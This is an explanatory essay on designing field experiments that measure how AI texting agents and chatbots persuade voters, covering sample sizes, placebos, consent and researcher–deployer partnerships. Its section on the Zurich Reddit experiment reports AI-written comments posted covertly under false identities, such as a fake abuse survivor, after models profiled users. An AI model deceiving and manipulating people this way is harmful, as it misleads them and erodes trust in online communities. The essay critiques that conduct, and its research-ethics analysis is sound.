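By Convos's count, about 1.9% of the voters it texted in Wisconsin had a conversation. If a conversation moves people by 10 points, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.19 points. Researchers would measure the 0.19 and divide it by 0.019 to recover the 10. If some people in the control group also find the agent, perhaps on the campaign's website, the uptake in the formula is the difference between the two groups' conversation rates.

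Nickerson lists five assumptions behind the division:

- Chance alone decides who is in which group.
- One person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else.
- Being assigned to contact makes a conversation more likely.
- Nobody does the opposite of their assignment, talking to the agent only if the campaign leaves them alone.
- Assignment affects the outcome only through the conversation.

The last assumption is doubtful for campaign texts, because people can react to a text without answering it. Suppose an unwanted text lowers support for the candidate by 0.1 points among those who don't reply. The average effect then falls from 0.19 to about 0.09 points. Dividing by the uptake of 0.019 gives an estimate of under 5 points for the effect of a conversation, when the true effect is 10. The division multiplies any such error by 53. The 0.09 is still the right estimate for the campaign manager,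 who wants to know the overall effect of the texts.

Even if every assumption holds, the result applies only to the kind of people who reply. The experiment can't show how the 98.1% who didn't reply would have responded to a conversation.

### Randomizing after the reply

The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told KERA News that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI steps in when the recipient engages. That handover is a convenient moment to randomize. The campaign sends everyone the same opening text, and when someone replies, its software randomly assigns them to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. The comparison then includes only people who replied, so non-repliers don't dilute the effect.

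Researchers call the neutral conversation a placebo, and they used it in canvassing experiments long before chatbots. In a 2002 experiment in Denver that Nickerson describes, canvassers urged some households to vote and others to recycle, and left a third group alone. Rain cancelled two days of work, few volunteers came, and the canvassers spoke to only 17% of the people they tried to reach. Among people who spoke to them, 48% of those urged to vote did so, compared with 39% of those urged to recycle, a difference of 9 points with a standard error of 4. Comparing the whole voting group with the people left alone, and dividing by uptake, gave an estimate of 13 points with a standard error of 10, which is too uncertain to rule out zero.

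A placebo has to attract the same kind of people as the real treatment without affecting the outcome. These requirements can conflict. Nickerson imagines a study of political documentaries in which the comparison group watches *Shakespeare in Love*, which is unlikely to change anyone's politics but would attract a different audience. Randomizing people after they have replied to the same text avoids most of this problem. The placebo's topic still must not affect the outcome, so a chat about where to vote would be a poor placebo in a study of turnout.

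Comparing only completed conversations can also bias the result if different kinds of people drop out of the treatment and control conversations. If an argumentative agent drives away opponents after two messages and a control chat about recycling doesn't, the agent will look more persuasive than it is. Researchers can avoid this by including everyone who replied in the analysis, however soon they left.

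This design gives no information about people who never reply, including those who read the opening text and resented it. A campaign can study both people who reply and people who don't by texting everyone on its list except a randomly chosen group, then randomly assigning those who reply to different conversations.

### Encouraging people to use an assistant

Researchers can't easily force people to start or stop talking to ChatGPT or Claude, but they can encourage a random group to use an assistant and compare everyone they encouraged with everyone they didn't. Suppose 60% of the encouraged group ask an assistant about the election, and 40% of the others do so anyway. The uptake in the formula is the difference, 20%, and the result applies only to people who asked because of the encouragement. It doesn't cover habitual users, who would have asked anyway and may be the people an assistant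 influences most.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim et al., 2025) used this design to study people who make videos for social media. The experiment is a useful model for research on assistants because the exposure lasted more than four months and took place in participants' own feeds. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged most of them to follow five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. They randomly assigned these participants to creators who mostly made progressive political videos, creators who mostly made videos about other subjects with some progressive content, or creators who avoided politics. One control group got no encouragement, and another group got progressive messages by text and email.

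The researchers also randomly varied the strength of the encouragement. Some people got only recommendations, others could earn $1 for each creator they followed, and others could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the videos. Recommendations alone increased viewing modestly. People offered the quizzes reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group. The quizzes covered only non-political details so that they wouldn't themselves teach people about politics.

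Shortly before the election, people who were quizzed about either kind of progressive creator were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those who followed non-political creators. They also became about 10 percentage points more likely to favour liberal over conservative causes when donating. Those who followed the political creators were several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. None of the creators had a detectable effect on turnout.

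The non-political creators were supposed to be a placebo, but people encouraged to follow them became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the quizzes got people to spend more time on social media, where right-leaning content was doing well. Comparing the progressive groups with this placebo therefore gives a larger effect than comparing them with people who got no encouragement. The researchers could detect this only because they had both control groups. An experiment that pays people to ask an assistant about cooking as a placebo could have the same problem if those people then ask it about the news.

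Chmel and colleagues think their results probably understate creators' influence on long-term followers, because four months may be too short to form a strong attachment. An experiment that gets people to try a new assistant would have the same limitation.

### Changing the product

The company that runs an assistant can randomly vary the product, for example by switching off its memory of past conversations for some users. Recruitment is easy because everyone in the experiment already uses the assistant. Meta used this approach to test two models for writing advertisements.

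An experiment that compares two versions of an assistant measures the effect of the difference between them, not the effect of the assistant itself. If an assistant leans left both with and without memory, users of the two versions may not differ in their views, even though both versions influenced them.

Withholding the whole assistant from a random group would come closer to measuring its total effect, but could still miss much of it. Chmel and colleagues cite experiments in which deactivating or reconfiguring Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and X for some users affected what they knew about politics but had limited effects on their attitudes. One explanation is that earlier use had already changed people's views. If a year of using an assistant has changed someone's mind about immigration, losing access for a month may not change it back. Studies of people who start using social media tend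 to find larger political effects than studies of people who stop, so a company could learn more by giving random users a new feature than by removing an old one.

Many users never ask an assistant about politics, and they dilute the average effect just as people who ignore texts do. Researchers can limit the analysis to users who asked about politics before the experiment began. They shouldn't select users by what they asked afterwards, because the treatment may affect who asks.

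### Choosing an outcome

Turnout is the easiest political outcome to measure in the United States because researchers can look up almost everyone on the list in public records, without a survey. But the records don't show vote choice, so an agent that persuades a thousand Republicans to vote for a Democrat would appear to have had no effect. Officials publish vote totals by precinct, which researchers can use if they randomize whole precincts, but an effect of 0.19 points would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between precincts.

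Surveys can cover votes and opinions, but few people answer them. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) puts response rates to telephone surveys at under 10%. In one of its examples, canvassers speak to 20% of the people they try to reach and move those they speak to by 5 points, so the average effect across everyone they try to reach is 1 point. Detecting that effect takes about 80,000 completed surveys. If only 10% of people respond, the canvassers have to try to reach 400,000 voters to get enough surveys from the treatment group, and the experiment costs $1.6 million.

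Broockman and colleagues recommend surveying people online first, contacting only those who respond, using a placebo, and combining several questions into one score. About 75% of people who complete the first survey also complete the next one. In their own canvassing study, combining questions raised the correlation between people's earlier and later answers from 0.5 to 0.9. A first survey with one question cuts the required sample by 25%, and one with the combined score cuts it by 81%, according to the sample-size formula for online trials. In their main example, the four practices together reduce the cost from over $1 million to about $20,000.

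A first survey may cost more than it saves in a study of AI texting, because most people who complete it will never answer the text. Suppose a text costs five cents, a completed survey costs $5, and researchers need 800 survey responses from people who replied. If 1.9% of people reply to the text and 7% of those complete the survey, the researchers would send about 600,000 texts and spend about $34,000. With a first survey, they would need only 152 responses instead of 800, but they would have to survey about 10,700 people beforehand, which would raise the total to about $55,000. It would be cheaper for the agent to ask for the person's opinion by text as soon as they reply, before the software assigns the conversation.

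Companies and charities already record purchases and donations, so researchers can measure these without relying on people to answer a survey. But a campaign's donation records leave out supporters who give nothing and people who gave to the other side. A donor may also give in October what she would otherwise have given in November, so researchers need to follow the records long enough to see whether the total rises. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that attitudes and actions can respond differently to persuasion, so donations can't replace a measure of opinion.

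Measuring several outcomes costs more but can show whether effects differ between them. Chmel and colleagues combined surveys with donation choices, the YouTube histories of 1,149 people and the voting records of 1,771 who agreed to share them. By January, the attitude differences had weakened, but the effect on donations was still visible.

### Timing and dropout

Because persuasion fades, researchers also need a later survey, but its results will also reflect whatever else has affected people's views since the conversation. In the two weeks before the 2024 election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues gave registered voters either AI-written rebuttals of election rumours or AI-written material on neutral voting topics (*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, 2026). They surveyed 5,432 people at the time and 4,385 in the week after the election.

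The rebuttals reduced belief in the rumours both times. They also increased trust in elections before the vote, but the researchers found no effect of the same size afterwards. Linegar and colleagues point out that supporters of the winning side tend to trust elections more once they know the result, which happens in both groups and could have hidden the rebuttals' effect. Surveying people shortly before a big event, as well as after it, makes such a hidden effect easier to detect.

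Dropout is a more serious problem if the treatment affects who leaves. Broockman and colleagues give the example of phone calls in support of Hillary Clinton that make Trump supporters less willing to answer a later survey. Suppose the calls change nobody's mind, and each group has 1,000 people, half of whom support Clinton. If 100 of the Trump supporters who got a call refuse the survey, Clinton's support among the rest is 500 out of 900, or 56%, so the calls appear to have raised her support by nearly 6 points. The experiment underestimates the effect if the people who were persuaded leave instead, perhaps because they later felt manipulated.

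Equal dropout rates don't rule this out, because different kinds of people may leave each group. If researchers measured opinions at the start, they can check whether the people who remain in each group started with similar views. They can also calculate the result under extreme assumptions about the people who left. In the Clinton example, her support in the group that got calls would be 50% if all 100 missing people opposed her and 60% if they all supported her, so the effect could be zero.

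Payments can prevent some of the dropout. The quizzes gave some of Chmel and colleagues' participants more reason to stay, so the others entered lotteries that made the maximum payment the same for everyone. Overall, 75% of participants completed the final survey. Dropout did not differ significantly across the groups as a whole, but people given quizzes about political creators were still less likely to drop out than the control group.

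### How many people

The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a trial with low uptake needs far more people. The table uses the sample-size formula for online trials with 1.9% uptake, a yes-or-no outcome at a 50% baseline, and no earlier measure of people's opinions.

| Effect among those who engage | People per group when randomizing contact | People per group when randomizing after the reply | Texts needed to get those replies |
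|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.1 million | 400 | 42,000 |
| 5 points | 4.4 million | 1,600 | 168,000 |
| 2 points | 27.7 million | 10,000 | 1.1 million |

Measuring a 10-point effect by randomizing contact requires texting 1.1 million people and leaving another 1.1 million uncontacted. Many campaigns don't have that many voters to contact. Measuring the 0.04-point gain from replacing volunteers with AI would require 25 million people per group.

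A small campaign can still learn something by randomizing voters after they reply. If the West Virginia campaign had left another 23,000 voters alone for comparison, its estimate of the effect among those who engaged would have had a margin of error of about 54 points in either direction, too wide to be useful. Randomly splitting its 400 conversations between persuasion and a neutral topic would have reduced the margin to about 10 points. Vector Political's 35,000 conversations, split the same way, could detect an effect on turnout of about 1.5 points, although the estimate would be an average over many candidates and messages.

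A campaign may not want half of its conversations to be about a neutral topic like recycling. If only 20% are neutral, it needs 56% more conversations in total to get the same precision as an even split. The number needed rises quickly as the split becomes more uneven. Linegar and colleagues assigned 90% of people to a chatbot and 10% to an article, and say they could therefore detect only large differences between the two.

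The figures in the table also apply only if the effect hasn't faded and no one has dropped out by the time researchers measure it. If only 40% of a 10-point effect remains after a month, as in the 2025 British experiments, researchers need 2,500 people per group instead of 400. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 66% of participants came back after five weeks. At that rate, researchers would have to start with about 3,800 people per group, which would take about 400,000 texts.

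### Changes during the experiment

A developer may update the model halfway through the experiment. Suppose the old version moves people by 8 points and the new one by 12, and each handles half of the conversations. The measured effect will be 10 points, which is too high for the old version and too low for the new one. The error is harder to predict if most of the neutral conversations took place before the update and most of the persuasive ones after it, because the difference between the two groups then also reflects the effect of a month of campaign news.

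Researchers can ask the deployer to use a fixed version of the model for the whole study. If that isn't possible, they can record the version used in each conversation and keep assigning people to the treatment and control groups throughout, so that each version has its own control group. A company that controls model updates can also measure the effect of an update by giving it to a random group of users first.

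Campaigns also change what they do as they learn. KERA News reports that AI agents collect information about what voters want, which campaigns use to shape their later messages. To measure everything the agent contributes, the campaign has to keep these improved messages away from the control group, or the experiment will underestimate the agent's contribution. The campaign has to give both groups the same messages and calls afterwards if it wants to measure only the effect of the conversation. If volunteers call only the people who talked to the agent, for example, the experiment will overestimate that effect.

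Some campaigns run out of money or staff before they have contacted everyone. Nickerson describes a 2001 experiment in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where a community group planned to canvass most of the city but moved many of its workers to a nearby mayoral race. The original plan covered 19,184 voters, but canvassers reached only 3% of the treatment group, so analysing all of those voters would have given a standard error of 17 percentage points. The researchers had randomly assigned the voters on each street to treatment or control, so they could analyse only the streets that canvassers visited. Among the 1,900 people on those streets, they found that a conversation raised turnout by 14 points, with a standard error of 5. A texting campaign can do the same by dividing its list into random batches, each with its own control group, and analysing only the batches it sends.

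## Consent and the unauthorised Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, the Reddit forum that gave OpenAI's ChangeMyView test its name. They wanted to measure persuasion among people who didn't know they were being studied. Although asking for consent can distort such a measurement by affecting who takes part and how they respond, it also gives people the chance to refuse.

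### How the accounts worked

The researchers gave their reasons in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which argued that earlier trials took place in artificial settings and often used paid participants who knew they were being observed. The forum had almost four million members who chose their own topics. It also recorded an outcome without a survey, because the person who starts a discussion awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

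The researchers' software picked new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, models saw only the post.
- In the personalized condition, they also got the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
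- In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

Each time, the system generated 16 replies and a model chose the best one in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours. The researchers say that one of them read every comment before it went up.

The instructions for the profiling model stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, but the users had done neither.

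The accounts also pretended to be people with relevant experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some identity, including ordinary claims about a job as well as claims of trauma.

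### What the draft claimed

According to the draft, posters awarded a delta to 18% of personalized comments, 17% of generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model, compared with about 3% of human comments. No journal reviewed these results, and the researchers later agreed not to publish them, so they are much weaker evidence than the published trials.

A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. The poster decides whether to award one, and may do so for a minor concession or out of courtesy. The researchers had no before-and-after ratings of posters' views, and no later survey to check whether any change lasted. People who post in the forum have already accepted that their view may be wrong, so they are probably easier to persuade than most people.

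The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted. If posters who found the replies annoying were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The Decoder reports totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments, a rate of about 8%. That isn't directly comparable with the draft's rates, because the total may include follow-up replies as well as comments on the dropped posts, but it shows how much the measured rate depends on which comments are counted.

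Nobody knows how many of the other accounts were human either. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that the comparison assumes other members weren't using AI to improve their own arguments. If some were, the 3% rate doesn't measure human persuasion alone. And if an automated account wrote the original post, a delta from it doesn't mean that a person changed their mind.

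Profiling the posters was one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, and it had no clear benefit. Personalized comments did about 1 percentage point better than generic ones, but with roughly 160 posts in each condition, the margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus 8 points.

The researchers also reported that no user had suspected the comments of being AI-generated, and took this as a sign that automated accounts could blend into online communities. But *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers told the forum that 21 of their 34 original accounts were "shadow-banned" within two weeks, meaning that other members could no longer see their posts. Something unrelated to AI may have triggered the bans.

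### How the forum found out

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and asked to tell members about it. The moderators wanted them to apologize and not to publish. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers refused, although the statement they supplied for members did apologize for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. After more than a month of discussion, the moderators announced the experiment themselves on 26 April.

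A university ethics committee told the researchers in advance that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and that they should justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers described the study as approved, but the university told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force. The moderators alleged that the researchers had added personalization without going back to the committee.

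According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university first gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said that formal legal demands would follow. Within days, the researchers had decided not to publish, and the university had promised an investigation, stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before future experiments. One of the researchers reported receiving dozens of death threats.

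The moderators later released an archive of the comments with Reddit's permission, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed it in 2026. The results of the university's investigation and of Reddit's legal demands do not appear to be public.

### Did the experiment need secrecy?

The researchers argued that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and because malicious actors would not announce themselves. They added that the question was important to society, that no comment had advocated a harmful position, and that their 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible in a forum that gets 7,000.

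The researchers were right that asking for consent would have changed the experiment, but that justifies some of their deceptions better than others. Studying how people respond to unlabelled AI comments requires hiding that a model wrote them, but it doesn't require inventing a rape survivor. A propagandist might well invent one, but the researchers didn't randomly vary whether a comment used a false identity, so they couldn't measure how much the false identities added to persuasion. A poster who changed their mind after reading a survivor's story may have been persuaded by false testimony rather than by an argument.

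The moderators said that they would have refused permission. One of them told Retraction Watch that they regularly help researchers, but that this team had manipulated members instead of just observing them. The moderators cited OpenAI's approach as less intrusive, because it had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. But the original posters never saw those models' replies, so OpenAI's test couldn't have answered the Zurich team's question.

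Hackenburg and colleagues came closer in 2026, when they got participants' consent but kept them uncertain whether a person or an AI was writing. Their study gave up only the natural setting. The philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that the general finding in the Reddit experiment's draft matched what laboratory experiments had already shown, which suggests that researchers learned little from keeping the experiment secret.

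The harm also went beyond the people who got replies, and an individual poster's consent would not have addressed that wider harm. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) says the experiment also wronged the marginalized people whom the accounts impersonated and other researchers, who depend on public trust.

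### Ways of asking for consent

**Full consent** protects people best, because they know what will happen and can refuse or leave. It also distorts the results most, because volunteers may be unusually persuadable and may guess the aim. Still, researchers can study quite harmful persuasion this way. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants agreed to take part after reading that they might see inaccurate information. Those who had heard a model argue for a conspiracy theory got a correction before they left.

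**General consent in advance** means asking people to accept some experiments over, say, the next six months without telling them when or on what subject. They are less likely to be on guard at any moment, although some may become suspicious of everything they read. That suspicion would affect treatment and control groups alike, so the comparison would be fair but might understate the effect on people who suspect nothing. Volunteers may still differ from everyone else. General consent also protects people only partly, since someone might agree to "experiments on persuasion" and be horrified by a fake story of abuse. Researchers could let people rule out subjects in advance. This approach suits texts or private chats better than a public forum, where members who never agreed would read the same comments.

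**Consent with later disclosure** barely affects how people behave during the experiment, because they learn about it only afterwards. They can then have their data removed, which biases the results if those who withdraw differ from those who don't. Suppose a model persuades 100 of 500 people, and half of those 100 withdraw out of embarrassment while everyone else stays. The measured rate falls from 20% to 11%. Disclosure lets researchers correct false claims, but it can't undo the experience. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, note that it also has practical limits in large or anonymous online studies. Some people will have left the site or won't read the message. The Zurich researchers always intended to disclose their experiment, and the reaction shows that members don't necessarily accept a later explanation as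 a substitute for being asked.

Debriefing can still make researchers more careful, because they know they will have to explain themselves. *Empirically Studying Research Ethics with Interface* describes the political scientist Scott Desposato's proposal to make debriefing a standard for field experiments, partly for this reason.

Asking the moderators for permission would have let them consider harm to the forum as well as to individual members, and demand changes such as a ban on false identities. But moderators can't really consent on behalf of four million people, and communities that say yes may be more trusting than those that say no. Announcing the experiment may also make members more suspicious. A commenter at Retraction Watch suggested asking members whether they would accept deceptive posts in general, without giving details of any particular study. The commenter expected them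 to refuse, but argued that expecting a refusal is never a good reason not to ask.

A waiver lets researchers proceed without consent, and it adds the least bias of any approach. Sen and colleagues list four conditions from American federal rules. The risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, the research must not be practicable without the waiver, and researchers should give people more information afterwards where appropriate. Participants' protection then depends on how well a committee applies these conditions. A useful check is to describe the experiment to a separate group of similar people first and ask whether they would object to being in it.

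The Zurich experiment was not subject to the American rules, but they would have been hard for the researchers to meet. The false stories about sexual abuse created a risk for readers with similar experiences, and the accounts broke community rules that members relied on. A lender testing two wordings of a routine payment reminder could meet the American rules much more easily.

The strongest argument for waiving consent applies to changes that would happen anyway. A 2015 post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center argues that an experiment without consent can be more ethical than imposing an untested practice on everyone. Companies already change their chatbots for millions of users without asking them, and testing an update on a random half first would expose fewer people. The argument doesn't apply to the Zurich experiment, because nobody would have received those comments without it.

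The argument that a partner would have acted anyway also becomes weaker when researchers influence what the partner does. The American Prospect (2011) gives the example of researchers who advise police on using water cannons against protesters so that they can study the results. Those researchers can't say that the police would have done the same without them. Similarly, researchers could randomize AI texts that a campaign had already decided to send, but they would share responsibility for any they helped to write.

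Some evidence suggests that people care about disclosure in particular. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* describes research in which nearly 40% of users valued transparency most when judging social media experiments, a larger share than chose the purpose of the research or its impact. An experiment with a consent waiver could therefore still cause anger if researchers never disclose it.

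### Experiments during elections

If researchers persuade enough consenting voters to change who wins an election, they also change who governs the people in the district who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

A political science experiment on Montana voters went badly in 2014. Shortly before the election, researchers from Stanford University and Dartmouth College sent mailers to about 100,000 of the state's voters. The mailers placed state supreme court candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, with Barack Obama and Mitt Romney as reference points. The researchers wanted to test whether this information would lead more people to vote in these officially nonpartisan races. But the mailers looked official because they carried Montana's state seal and the title of a voter information guide.

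State officials complained, and the presidents of both universities wrote to the voters to apologize. In 2015, Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices concluded that the project had broken the state's campaign laws because nobody had registered it or reported its spending. The researchers had considered the mailing a study of participation, but under Montana law it counted as campaigning.

Suppose half of the 100,000 recipients voted, and the mailer moved 2% of those voters from one candidate to the other. Those 1,000 people would change the margin by 2,000 votes. Before they start, researchers can do this calculation with the largest effect they think possible and compare the result with the margin they expect in the race.

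The number of people an experiment persuades depends heavily on its design. In the texting example with a 10-point effect, randomizing contact means texting 1.1 million people, which would persuade about 2,100. Randomizing people after they reply requires only 400 persuasive conversations, which would persuade about 40. If the campaign had already planned to text everyone, the experiment would reduce the campaign's influence on the election, because some voters would get no text or a neutral conversation.

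Researchers who run their own experiment can reduce the risk further by choosing races that aren't close, although voters there may be easier or harder to persuade than voters in close races. They can also have the agent argue for each candidate equally often, as Lin and colleagues did with their chatbots. If both versions are about equally persuasive, their effects on the result will roughly cancel out, and the researchers can still measure each one. A campaign wouldn't agree to argue for its opponent, so only researchers who deploy the agent themselves can balance it this way. They would then have to find the voters, get their consent and comply with election law without a campaign's help.

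## Partnerships between researchers and deployers

Most field experiments on deployed models need the deployer's cooperation. Outside researchers can recruit people, survey them and set up their own chatbot, but only OpenAI can decide which ChatGPT users get a new model, read their conversations with it and track when it changes. A campaign or charity has similar control over its own texting agent.

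Deployers also need researchers, because few people would believe a company that studied itself and announced that its chatbot manipulates nobody. But outside researchers might find that the chatbot does manipulate people, or that a political campaign paid for texts that lost it votes. Researchers take a risk too, since they may spend years on results that the deployer then delays or misrepresents. Users give up some privacy and have no say in the negotiations.

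Deployers also hope for different results. A firm that sells AI texting to campaigns would like a large persuasive effect, while a company accused of swaying elections would like a small one. A good agreement prevents either kind of deployer from influencing the result.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

In the best-documented partnership of this kind, Meta (then called Facebook) let a group of outside academics study the 2020 US presidential election through experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook (2020) announced that the group would preregister its plans, ask participants for consent and make its articles free to read, and that other researchers would get de-identified data.

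In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested the effect of removing political advertisements. For the six weeks before the election, Meta replaced them with other advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen users. The study covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The results, first released in 2025, showed no detectable effect on turnout, vote choice, donations, political knowledge or polarization. Only Meta could have removed the advertisements or counted how many the control group saw, which averaged 23 a week on Facebook.

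The advertisements may still have been worth buying. On Facebook, $1,000 of presidential advertising gained a party an estimated 14 net votes, or about $71 per vote. (Someone who switches from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes.) The confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 30 votes, so the advertisements could have had no effect or could have gained a vote for every $33. The study is also weak evidence about persuading undecided voters, because campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters. About 46% of the presidential advertisements that the Facebook control group saw asked for donations, and 26% tried to persuade.

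Even with Meta's help, the researchers relied on volunteers. Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users, and about 194,000 (1.3%) agreed to take part. The researchers had planned to continue the advertising experiment into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped showing political advertisements when the election arrived. Deployers will rarely promise that their business decisions won't interrupt a study, so researchers should plan studies that are still useful if they end early.

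### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project as an independent observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and read drafts, emails and the project's governing documents. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but concluded that the project should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) had claimed that they had "full operational and intellectual independence".

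*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview in which Wagner gave his reasons. The academics controlled the design and the interpretation, but only within limits that Meta set. Some of them wanted to invent new feed features and test whether these reduced polarization, but Meta refused. Meta could also object to anything that might endanger users' privacy or break the law. Companies are unlikely to give up that kind of veto, but an agreement can list the permitted grounds for refusing and require the deployer to put every refusal in writing, so that researchers can publish the refusals with their results.

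The academics also never had individual users' data on their own computers. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but they had to know what to ask for. One team asked for data on who follows whom and was told no. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything.

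A written inventory of the deployer's data would prevent much of this guesswork. For a chatbot, it would list conversations, stored memories, system prompts, refusals and any experiments the company has already run on its users.

The order of publication also caused suspicion. The group planned 17 papers, and Meta recommended finishing the experiments on its platforms first. Meta's researchers thought the experiments were the least likely to find large effects. They were also the easiest to analyse, so the advice may have been innocent, but the first headlines suited Meta. Researchers and companies can avoid this suspicion by agreeing on an order, or on a deadline for every paper, before anyone sees the results. Deadlines matter even more for AI. The advertising study reached a journal in March 2026, more than five years after the election, and a chatbot study that took as long would probably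 describe a model nobody uses any more.

Allcott and colleagues report that the lead academics controlled the text of the papers and that Meta could not block any result. Meta could still describe the results in its own way. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the results added to research showing little evidence that Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. The journal *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but held it back when the academics protested. An agreement can ban such early statements. It can also keep the results from executives until shortly before publication, as this one did, although that stops the company from acting on them sooner.

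Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Wagner thinks such a study shouldn't depend entirely on the company's funding. He also points out that not all researchers can refuse payment, because these academics needed their universities' resources to hire research assistants and a public relations firm. A foundation or public research council could pay the researchers instead, while the deployer pays for messages it would have sent anyway.

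### A control group that changed

The dispute over another of the 2020 experiments shows why an agreement has to cover changes to the product. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared Facebook's usual algorithm-ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the usual feed, which seemed to show that the algorithm protects people from misinformation.

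But Meta changed the usual feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using other data from Meta, they estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24%.

By a rough calculation, undoing a 24% cut would raise the usual feed's untrustworthy content from 59.1% to about 78% of the new feed's level, so the algorithm's advantage would be about 22% instead of 40.9%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the changes covered only part of the experiment and something else may have caused some of the drop. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently.

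Guess and colleagues replied that their conclusions still stand and that they had compared the new feed only with the one Facebook was using at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Wagner said Meta had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

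The study was preregistered, but preregistration binds only the researchers. As Bagchi and colleagues note, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is being studied could change its product to look better. A new system prompt or a stricter safeguard could have the same effect in a chatbot. An agreement that fixes the model version should therefore also cover the system's instructions, safeguards and search tools, and give researchers a dated log of any changes before they analyse the results.

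Researchers also need to check that the deployer actually randomized what each user received. One way is to assign everyone in advance. The deployer sends the researchers a list of code numbers, one for each user. The researchers run a published program that assigns each code to a group, starting from a number nobody could have chosen, such as the result of next week's lottery. Anyone with the list and the program can reproduce the assignment and compare it with the deployer's record of what each user received.

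### A canvassing firm and a government institute

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by running the system themselves. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute paid for the work and a commercial firm, AppcoUK, supplied the fundraisers. The firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, so its staff knew the cause well. The researchers paid them £140 an hour.

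AppcoUK agreed to a public test that its staff could lose, and its staff lost. Its willingness is encouraging for anyone looking for a partner, although a defeat in typed chats with strangers may not worry a canvassing firm much. The researchers chose the models, assigned the participants and kept the records without relying on the firm. This independence meant they had to test paid volunteers rather than the charity's own donors.

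The study also set a precedent for handling transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues published their code, the data needed to reproduce their results and 24 example conversations, but not the other transcripts. The institute doesn't allow researchers to share transcripts with third parties, both because people often reveal personal details in them and because transcripts marked with how far each person's opinion moved can be used to train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg's team had used such data to make models more persuasive in 2025.

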